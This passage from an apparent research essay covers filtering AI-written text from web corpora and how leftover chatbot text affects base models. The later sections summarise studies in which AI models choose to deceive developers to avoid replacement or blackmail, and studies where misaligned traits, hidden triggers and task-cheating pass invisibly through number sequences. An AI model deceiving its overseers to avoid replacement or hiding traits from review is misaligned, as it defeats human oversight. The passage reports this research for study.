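A reliable site can also become unreliable. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates at random. One site on employee benefits kept the same author name and topics throughout, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic. In other cases, new owners had taken over an old address. CGS.org belonged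 to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Anyone using a list of reliable sites from 2021 therefore needs to check the sites' recent pages.

### Stock phrases

The filter that takes the least compute searches for phrases that chatbots overuse. In 2024, Hugging Face, the company that built the FineWeb dataset, counted how often seven of them appeared in each Common Crawl snapshot: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their combined frequency was roughly constant until the snapshot from early spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

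The FineWeb team used this count only as a rough sign of how AI text was spreading across whole snapshots. They warned that people also use these phrases and that many ChatGPT texts contain none of them. Both are serious problems for a filter that judges single pages.

Pew's list of 27 AI-typical words and phrases includes "key", "significant" and "valuable", which are also common in human writing. In the first half of 2023, when the detector flagged less than 2% of pages, the listed terms already appeared about 12 times per 10,000 words on newly published pages. At that rate, a 1,000-word page would contain about one on average, so a filter that dropped every page with a match would discard many human pages. By 2026 the rate had roughly doubled to 26 per 10,000 words. This is a clear trend across thousands of pages, but the terms are weak evidence that any one page was written by AI.

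Chatbots' habits also change, so a list from 2023 would gradually become less useful. These words were slightly more common in late 2025 than in 2026, while em dashes continued to increase.

A few traces are nearly conclusive evidence that a chatbot wrote a page. He and Govindan found a site whose car maintenance guides each began with the marker that chatbots put before a block of HTML code, which someone had evidently pasted in with the rest of the answer. A filter for such leftovers is worth running because it takes almost no resources, but any publisher who reads a page before posting it will remove them. The phrase "as a large language model" is less conclusive because it also appears in human-written articles about chatbots.

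### How page detectors work

Detectors combine many weak signals. Some are ordinary classifiers, such as Open Pangram, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on labelled human, AI-edited and fully AI-written text. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and the user chooses a threshold. Pew flagged any page scoring at least 0.2. A lower threshold catches more text that AI has lightly edited but also flags more human-written pages.

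Other detectors need no labelled examples. Binoculars compares the predictions of two closely related language models, $P$ and $Q$. For a text with tokens $x_i$, its score is

$$B = \frac{-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i \sum_v Q(v \mid x_{<i}) \log P(v \mid x_{<i})},$$

where $v$ runs over every token that could come next. The numerator measures how improbable the actual text is according to $P$. The denominator measures how improbable it would be on average if $Q$ had chosen each token. Dividing by it allows for subjects on which any text is hard to predict. Human writing tends to contain more unexpected words and so gets a higher score. One common rule treats anything below about 0.9 as AI-written.

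This method also flags human text that the models have memorised. He and Govindan's system, which uses Binoculars, classified a site from 2014 as machine-written because it hosted the Bible.

### Measured accuracy

Visokay and colleagues tested both detectors on labelled collections. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts used for calibration.

| AI text caught | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
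|---|---|---|
| English, fully AI-written | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English, written by a person and a model together | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |

In the co-written texts, models had produced a median of 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram caught more of these than of the fully AI-written texts, but the collections differ, since current models helped write the co-written texts and most of the fully AI-written ones date from around 2023. Binoculars scored low on co-written text, which is a serious weakness for a refresh because many people now draft a page with a chatbot and then edit it. He and Govindan regard this tolerance of co-written text as an advantage because they want to find sites with little human input, but a researcher who needs a clean base model would usually want to remove such pages.

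The detectors did worse on real web pages than on benchmark texts. Open Pangram's target was a 1% false positive rate, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its false flags clustered on particular sites, probably because it reacted to their templates. Binoculars did even worse, and the team's statistical model suggests that it flagged human and AI-written text on web pages at nearly the same rate.

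Commercial detectors are more accurate. On the fully AI-written English texts, Pangram 4 missed 4% of those the open version caught and 36% of those the open version missed, so it caught about 87% overall. In Graphite's tests, an earlier commercial version of Pangram caught 98.6% of articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and wrongly flagged 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release. But Graphite used unedited AI articles and did not test drafts that a person had rewritten.

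Commercial detectors can also disagree. The newspaper audit used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram, a competing detector, had labeled AI-written and 500 that it had labeled human-written. GPTZero labeled 108 of the first group human-written and 10 of the second group AI-written. The true authorship of the articles is unknown, so this doesn't show which detector was right.

Open detectors are worse at catching text from newer models. He and Govindan generated websites with nine models released in 2026. Their open detector, which had caught about 98% of sites from older models, missed every site by GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and two others. In a separate test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly labelled all 1,320 pages. Half were from 2014, and half were from a website builder whose pages the open detector could no longer recognise.

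The obstacle to checking pages this way is cost. He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites, with 15 pages from each, would cost over $100,000, or about 7 cents a page. If an average page has 1,000 tokens, checking a corpus of 6 billion tokens would cost about $400,000. That is far more than the cost of training Pythia on it, which takes a few days on one cloud machine. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram at about 30 texts a second. At that speed, it could check the same corpus in just over two days.

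A cheaper plan is to filter everything with an open detector and then run a commercial one on 1,000 random pages that passed. This would cost around $70 and show roughly how much AI text is left. If the commercial detector flagged 26 pages, the estimate would be 2.6%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The estimate would leave out any AI text that the commercial detector misses.

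### Stock phrases in the detector benchmarks

High benchmark scores can come from data that is too easy. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a benchmark with AI text from four models. They found obvious leftovers in 98.5% of the texts by Claude, usually an opening such as "Here is" and sometimes a refusal to do the task. Their searches matched 20,325 of the 56,000 texts across all four models, although some matches were false.

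To test whether a detector relied on the leftovers, the researchers trained one on the Claude texts, then added a sentence announcing "a 7 sentence abstract" to the start of 560 human texts. The detector's accuracy was 99.9% without the added sentence, but it correctly labelled only 12.1% of the altered texts as human. A detector trained on cleaned data labelled 97.1% of them correctly.

For filtering the web, the opposite error, missing AI-written text, matters more. Publishers usually delete such openings, and a detector that depends on them might miss the rest of the text. Dingfelder and Riess found only limited support for this worry. When they tested detectors on text about other subjects and from other models, the one trained on uncleaned data did about as well as the one trained on cleaned data. However, both were right only about 80% of the time, compared with 99.9% on familiar material.

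Open Pangram's published scores have a similar problem. It does almost perfectly on test texts from the same collection as its training data. When Visokay and colleagues left that collection out, the share of fully AI-written English text that Open Pangram detected fell from 90% to about 73%.

### Removing whole sites

If one source wrote most of a site, judging many of its pages together is more reliable than judging each alone. He and Govindan take 15 pages from a site, extract the main text, and reject pages that are too short, repetitive or similar to others on the site. They compute a Binoculars score for each page and summarise the 15 scores by every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier then labels the site from those nine numbers.

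With one page per site, the classifier missed 15.2% of machine-written sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. These error rates come from tests on text by older models. The system labelled 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, which the researchers treat as a minimum.

Many sites are too small for the method. Only a third of those with any usable pages had at least 15. The method also leaves AI-written pages on sites that people mostly wrote, such as a newspaper that uses a chatbot for one article in ten. If a site switched to AI text in 2023, removing the site discards everything its human authors wrote earlier, unless the researcher recovers those pages from old snapshots.

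Microsoft has removed whole domains on a far larger scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes MAI-Base-1, a base model trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase. Microsoft wanted the model to learn from human writing instead of imitating other AI models, so it used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written text from everything it collected.

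Most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages. A proprietary detector scored the pages, and staff then inspected domains by hand and dropped those with extensive AI-generated content. The team also avoided public training datasets and excluded sites such as Hugging Face that host them. Where it used a language model to extract useful sections from scientific pages, the model could keep or delete existing text but not add any.

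This shows that a company can filter for AI text and still train a capable model on pages from as late as September 2025. Microsoft AI gives no error rates for the detector and no estimate of how much AI text remained, so readers can't tell how clean the result was. Removing only domains with extensive AI content also leaves scattered AI pages on the others. Few researchers could inspect so many domains by hand, but a refresh needs only a tiny fraction of this data, and a small team could check the few thousand domains that supply most of that fraction.

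### Code

Detectors for prose are little help with code. Human code follows strict rules and repeats common patterns, so much of it is easy to predict, and Binoculars treats predictability as a sign of AI writing. The system by He and Govindan mostly avoids code because an early step deletes lines that don't end in punctuation. A tutorial with human-written explanations could therefore pass even if a chatbot wrote every code example.

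Microsoft's pipeline for GitHub uses the usual filters, which remove folders of downloaded or compiled files, very long files, data dumps and code that older tools generate automatically. It recognises this generated code from file names such as those ending in `_pb2.py`. These rules would not catch a normal file that a chatbot wrote. The pipeline's description mentions no AI-text detector, even though the data includes code from as late as June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

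A repository's history is a better filter for older code because it records the date of each change. A researcher could take files as they stood in November 2022, which would include code written with GitHub's Copilot since 2021 but no ChatGPT output. These files could also teach a model about later software. For example, pandas had already deprecated `append` by then, and many projects had probably switched to `concat`.

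For code written after that date, the safest choices are probably projects whose maintainers ban AI contributions, if the ban is credible. A researcher could also run a detector on the comments and documentation inside the code, joining those from several files because single comments are too short. A chatbot's tone is most likely to appear in comments, documentation and descriptions of changes. A researcher could also leave recent code out of the training text and put documentation in the prompt when a test needs it.

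### Working out the leftover share

The leftover share depends on the share of AI-written pages before filtering, $a$, the fraction of them that the detector catches, $c$, and the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags, $f$:

$$\text{leftover share} = \frac{a(1-c)}{a(1-c) + (1-a)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 35% of pages are AI-written, and that the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human pages. Out of 1,000 pages, 350 are AI-written and 17.5 of these get through. Of the 650 human pages, 643.5 remain. AI-written pages therefore make up 17.5/661, or about 2.6%, of the filtered pages. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, that is about 160 million tokens of AI-written text. If only 10% of pages are AI-written before filtering, the remaining share is about 0.6%, or 33 million tokens.

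The 1% false positive rate is realistic for Open Pangram at Pew's threshold. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before people were publishing chatbot text, so nearly all of those flags must have been mistakes. The 95% is harder to defend. The table repeats the calculation with measured error rates.

| Detector | AI pages caught | Human pages flagged | Leftover from 10% | Leftover from 35% |
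|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 10% (600 million tokens) | 35% (2.1 billion) |
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 0.6% (33 million) | 2.6% (160 million) |
| Open Pangram, tested by Visokay and colleagues | 72% | 4.5% | 3.2% (190 million) | 13.6% (820 million) |
| Commercial Pangram, tested by Graphite | 98.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% (9 million) | 0.8% (46 million) |

The share of AI-written pages left after filtering depends far more on the detector's misses than on its false flags. In the example, raising the false flags from 1% to 10% would increase that share only from 2.6% to 2.9%, while lowering the catch rate from 95% to 90% would nearly double it. A fairly strict filter is therefore worth using, even if it discards some human pages, as long as there is enough text to spare.

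The calculation assumes that AI-written and human pages are equally long, which may not be true, and that later steps don't change the mix. Developers often keep only pages that a classifier rates as educational or well written. If the classifier favours fluent AI prose, as some retrievers do, the remaining share of AI-written text will rise. It makes sense to measure that share after the last step, on the text the model will train on.

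Using older snapshots can reduce the amount of AI-written text without a better detector. If half of the 6 billion tokens come from snapshots made before ChatGPT's release, the 160 million AI-written tokens in the example fall to 80 million. A shorter training run would reduce the amount further. The remaining AI-written text may still change a base model's behaviour.

### What else the filter removes

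AI text is not spread evenly across the web, so discarding 35% of recent pages would change the mix of subjects in the remaining 65%. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. Sites of companies that sell services or online software were especially common among the machine-written ones, while personal sites and those of organisations were rarely machine-written.

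Filtering out whole domains can make it harder to update a model's knowledge of software. The manuals for pandas, NumPy and PyTorch are on .org sites, where AI text is less common, but companies document many newer tools on their own .com sites. If a chatbot wrote a company's marketing blog, removing the whole domain could also remove a manual that the company's engineers wrote. Treating each subdomain as a separate site, as He and Govindan do, would keep the manual if it has its own subdomain, but not if a chatbot wrote it too.

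Filtering may remove a larger share of the text about the newest subjects. A software library released in 2019 has years of human-written tutorials and forum answers, but much of the explanation available for one released in 2026 may be AI-written, and a strict filter could leave almost nothing. A model trained on the filtered corpus would then learn more about 2021 than about 2026, even if the pages were spread evenly over those years before filtering.

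A researcher can estimate this loss before training by searching the corpus, before and after filtering, for answers to the questions that will test the refreshed model. If the original corpus contains answers to 500 questions and the filtered one contains only 400 of them, the filter has removed a fifth of the test answers the model could have learned. The researcher can then look for human-written pages that supply the 100 missing answers.

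## What leftover chatbot text does to a base model

Even a good filter lets some chatbot text through. In the earlier example, about 160 million tokens of it remained in a corpus of 6 billion. No published experiment seems to have measured what that much chatbot text, spread thinly through ordinary pages late in training, does to an old base model. Several experiments have tested something similar, but their results appear to conflict.

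### Text by chatbots and text about them

AI-text detectors flag text that a chatbot wrote, so human-written text about chatbots passes through. That text should stay in the corpus, because leaving it out would give a false picture of the years since 2022.

Text written by chatbots and text about chatbots can teach a model different things. A gardening guide by a chatbot contains examples of its prose style but no information about AI. A newspaper report about a chatbot that refused to write a scam email can teach the model that AI assistants refuse such requests, but the prose is a journalist's. Some pages contain both kinds of text, such as a long article about ChatGPT that quotes three paragraphs of its output. A detector that scores the whole page will probably not flag it.

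People were writing about talking machines before ChatGPT. Šekrst counted four phrases, including "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", in two collections of training text. They appear 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, a newer collection that includes some chatbot transcripts. But Dolma is about seven times as large, so the rate rose only from 0.36 to 0.54 per billion tokens.

### Assistant phrases in Pythia and OLMo 2

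To find out when models learn to describe themselves as AI, Šekrst gave the same prompts to 34 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and 32 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a base model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Šekrst also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. The table shows how often some phrases appear per billion tokens of training text.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues |
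|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

One test prompted the models with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six next words, including "feelings" and "access". In OLMo 2, the probability of "feelings" was 2% after the first billion training tokens, never rose above that, and ended at 0.13%, although Šekrst had expected it to rise as the model was trained on more text from the chatbot era. Pythia, whose training data contained no chatbot output, ended at 0.48%. Both models gave "access" a much higher probability, because people write that they don't have access to something far more often than that they don't have feelings. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens of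 dialogues then raised the probability of "feelings" to 25%.

Dolma contains "as an AI language model" 742 times and the dialogues contain it 1,737 times, a difference too small to explain this jump. But Dolma's examples are spread over 2.6 trillion tokens, so the phrase is more than 9,000 times as common per token in the dialogues. The dialogues also come at the end of training and put the phrase in the assistant's turn.

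The newer data did affect the OLMo base model. When Šekrst sampled continuations to questions such as "Are you conscious?", OLMo 2 wrote in the first person as an AI in 1.9% of them, compared with 0.15% for Pythia. This behavior appeared in OLMo 2 within the first 147 billion tokens and then stopped becoming more common. About three-quarters of the cases came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot, and the rate was only 0.8% for plain questions. Šekrst concludes that the base model could portray an AI character but did not answer as one by default.

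This is only partly reassuring for a refresh. The phrase counts suggest Dolma contains very little chat output, whereas chatbots have written or edited between a tenth and a third of recent web pages. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the mixture OLMo 2 was trained on. The study mostly measured how models describe themselves, and a model could pick up a chatbot's prose style or its reasons for refusing without calling itself an AI.

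### How few examples make an assistant

Experiments with fine-tuning suggest the opposite. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes how the number of examples needed fell during 2023. One team got a Llama model to follow instructions with 52,000 instruction-answer pairs, and another, in work called LIMA, soon got strong results with 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. At a few hundred tokens each, 1,000 pairs come to less than a million tokens. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) found that 100 samples were not enough for basic instruction-following, so there seems to be a lower limit.

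Training on answers without instructions may be enough to make a base model respond to instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models this way in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, and the models could respond to instructions afterwards. Chatbot answers on the web usually appear without their prompts, so they could in principle have a similar effect.

The fine-tuning in these experiments used only assistant answers, while a refresh corpus with a leftover share of 2.6% has about 37 tokens of other text for every token of assistant text. Training on that other text continually pushes the model back towards ordinary prose. The 160 million leftover tokens therefore have a weaker effect than 160 million tokens of fine-tuning would, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

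So little text can be enough partly because the base model already contains much of what post-training brings out. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that after only 0.22% of its pretraining, OLMo 3 had directions in its activations that correspond to character traits. Adding those early directions to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behavior.

Some recent base models already act like assistants. The Qwen 1.5 base model, for example, had no trouble with the chat format of its post-trained version. Qwen's developers have put instruction data into pretraining, which is much more concentrated than the chatbot text on stray web pages, so this doesn't contradict the OLMo 2 result.

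Refusals are harder to interpret. The base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused only 3% of harmless requests, the same share as their chat versions, so they weren't refusing at random. Another team had already found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022, according to the same post. A base model's refusals are therefore weak evidence that its training data contained chatbot text. Long refusals with moral explanations are stronger evidence than blunt ones like those from LLaMA 1.

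### Adding documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence on how text about AI affects a base model. It compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of terms to remove documents about AI and about hostile machines in fiction, 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The last two were each trained on ordinary web text plus 5.5 billion tokens (about 1%) of extra documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

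In each of the test's 4,174 scenarios, the model had to choose, as an AI assistant, between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being replaced. Some scenarios resembled the extra documents. The others came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents to match them.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
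|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Post-trained models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote the extra documents, so those documents are both assistant text and text about AI. But the same models wrote both sets, which moved the score in opposite directions on the first group of scenarios, so the content must have mattered, whatever effect the writers' style had. The second row is even more relevant to a refresh. There, the list of terms removed documents about AI regardless of who wrote them, and misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 points. A filter that perfectly removed AI-written text would still leave the human-written documents about AI, so even a refresh with no assistant text could change how a model expects an AI assistant to behave.

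The team then gave all four models identical post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of dialogue and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary web text. But the model trained with documents about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. It is therefore hard to predict how a model will behave after post-training from its score as a base model.

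Adding documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked nearly as well as using them throughout. One version received a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of them from these documents and half from replay. After post-training, it made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many of the documents over its whole training. Among the base models, adding the documents late had the largest effect. A refresh also comes at the end of training, though text about AI would rarely make up half of it.

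These results come from one training run per model and from questions with only two possible answers. The extra documents also lowered average scores on general tests by two to four points.

### Whether the effect spreads

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on 340 million tokens about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

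On the two-option scenarios, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On tests of ordinary chat, which covered behavior such as deception and blackmail, the two versions with extra documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without them. When the model acted as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that exposure to any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, which would explain why documents about bad behavior sometimes improved its scores.

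The effect therefore seems strongest on questions that resemble the documents, and it weakens with long reinforcement learning. An experiment on GPT-J or Pythia will probably use much lighter post-training than OpenAI did, or none, so the pretraining text can influence the model's answers more. A refresh is likely to affect the results if a researcher asks such a model how AI assistants behave. The risk is probably lower for a study of how a model learns arithmetic.

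### Hidden signals and shared starting models

Chatbot text might also carry traits that readers can't see. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything else and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named owls as its favorite animal much more often. The same method passed on misaligned behavior, and neither human readers nor language models could reliably find the trait in the data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result to a learned skill, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but notes that transfer depends heavily on the exact setup.

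This effect largely depends on the "teacher" and the "student" having started as the same model. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student built on the same model but not one built on Qwen2.5. If web text did have this effect, filtering it by content could not make it safe.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. A simple version applies to a student that learns to match the teacher's output scores. Suppose that both start with weights $\theta_0$ and that the teacher's training added a small change $\Delta$. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix that shows how the output scores respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^T J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The overlap between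 this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^T(\eta J^T J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student started from different weights, the step would use the student's own matrix in place of $J^T$ and could point in any direction relative to $\Delta$.

Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are partly protected from subliminal learning because they don't share a starting model with the chatbots that write most of the web's AI text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) still found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weakness to part of the signal being specific to one model's internal directions. A related effect called phantom transfer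 does pass between models, but it works through ordinary prose, which appears to keep faint traces of the trait that a careful reader can often find.

The danger is greater when a researcher generates the training text. Suppose someone fine-tunes GPT-J to follow instructions, has it rewrite recent articles, and then trains the original GPT-J on the rewrites. Because the two models share a starting point, the rewrites could pass on assistant habits even if every sentence looked neutral. Using the original GPT-J to write them avoids this problem.

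The training method also affects how strongly traits transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaks at a middle rank of low-rank adaptation and vanishes when training changes all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that loved cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More unique examples strengthened the effect, and with enough of them it appeared in full training as well. Low-rank adaptation makes a refresh easy to undo, but it is a poor choice for training on text from a close relative of the model.

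*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes tests on five copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that started from different random weights. A preference for entertainment topics passed between some copies, but transfer was not clearly stronger when the starting weights were the same. Two of the copies were better than the rest at both teaching and learning the trait. The training data were chosen and rejected answers to questions, some of them openly written by chatbots, so this is not a clean test of hidden signals. Still, the result suggests that the theorem, which covers one very small training step, may not predict what happens in a long training run.

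### Four measurements

The existing evidence isn't enough to predict how a particular refresh will affect a model, so the researcher has to test it. The test should use the same prompts and sampling settings before and after the refresh.

The simplest measurement is the probability the model assigns to stock assistant phrases, such as "As an AI, I", after various openings. It requires no generated text. The test should also include everyday phrases like "I don't have time" for comparison. If their probability rises as much, the model may just have become better at informal English.

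Measuring self-identification requires a large sample of generated text because the behavior is rare in base models. Šekrst drew 1,250 continuations per checkpoint. About 2 would contain a first-person claim to be an AI at Pythia's rate, and about 24 at OLMo 2's. A sample of 50 would probably miss the difference. Some prompts should mention AI and others should not. After a refresh, a model may well complete "I am a language model trained by" with "OpenAI" because the new text included news about the company. The same answer to "Who are you?" would be a stronger sign of leftover chatbot text. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects cases of chatbots that claimed to be another company's product, such as ByteDance's Seed model identifying itself as GPT. These were post-trained models, so the cases don't show how often a base model would do it.

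One hundred harmful requests are too few to detect a moderate change in a model's refusal rate. If a model refuses 13% before a refresh and 23% after it, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points when the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. With 1,000 requests, it is under 2 points. A matching set of harmless requests shows whether the model has started refusing everything. Someone should also read a sample of the refusals, since a change from blunt to moralising refusals could matter even if the rate stayed the same.

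The last measurement is whether the model follows instructions without having been trained to. The researcher can enter requests such as "List three rivers in France" with no examples or labels and count how often the model answers instead of adding more requests. A program can check many of these answers. It can also measure the probability the model assigns to the markers of common chat formats, which a model trained on the Pile should not have learned.

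All four measurements depend on the format of the prompt. When Šekrst prompted OLMo 2's finished assistant with plain text instead of its chat format, the share of continuations in which it called itself an AI fell from 34% to 5%. A test in only one format could therefore miss most of a learned habit. Direct questions can also miss habits. Feng and colleagues found student models that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary stories. Some of the prompts should therefore be everyday writing tasks, scored for typical chatbot phrasing.

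### Control runs

Any further training changes a model's answers somewhat, so a difference between the original and the refreshed model doesn't show what caused it. For this reason, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* recommends training one student on data without the trait. A refresh needs a similar control, and two more runs to separate the possible causes.

| Version | Text used for continued pretraining |
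|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Old text | Web pages from before November 2022 |
| Known dose | The same old pages, with 3% replaced by chatbot-written pages |
| Refresh | Filtered recent pages |
| Refresh without AI | The same recent pages, minus those about AI |

Every run should use the same number of tokens, learning rates, replay and filter. The old pages should come from the same kinds of sites as the recent ones. Otherwise a difference in subject matter could look like an effect of chatbots.

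Suppose the original model refuses 13% of harmful requests, the old-text version 16%, the refresh 22% and the known-dose version 25%. Further training by itself then accounts for 3 points and the recent text for another 6. The known dose of 3% assistant text adds 9 points to the old-text result, so if the effect is proportional to the dose, the recent text had the same effect as a 2% dose. If the version without AI topics refuses only 18%, pages about AI account for 4 of the 6 points, and leftover chatbot text on other subjects probably explains no more than the remaining 2. The effect may not be proportional, so testing two or three different doses would give a better estimate.

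The chatbot-written pages for the known dose should resemble what the filter misses. Chat transcripts would be a poor choice because they are more concentrated and easier to detect. A researcher could have several current chatbots write typical web articles, then run the articles through the filter and keep only those that pass.

Adding a known amount of chatbot text also tests how sensitive the measurements are. If replacing 3% of the text has no visible effect on any of the four measurements, then seeing no effect from a refresh is weak evidence that the refresh is clean. Repeating the run with 10% or 30% would show whether the measurements can detect chatbot text at all.

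Each version also needs at least one repeat with the pages in a different order, to show how much the scores vary by chance. Together with the refresh, this makes eight runs. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on 6 billion tokens per run would take four to six weeks in total on one cloud machine. Runs of 2 billion tokens would take about a third as long, and a researcher could test the whole procedure on a smaller Pythia first.
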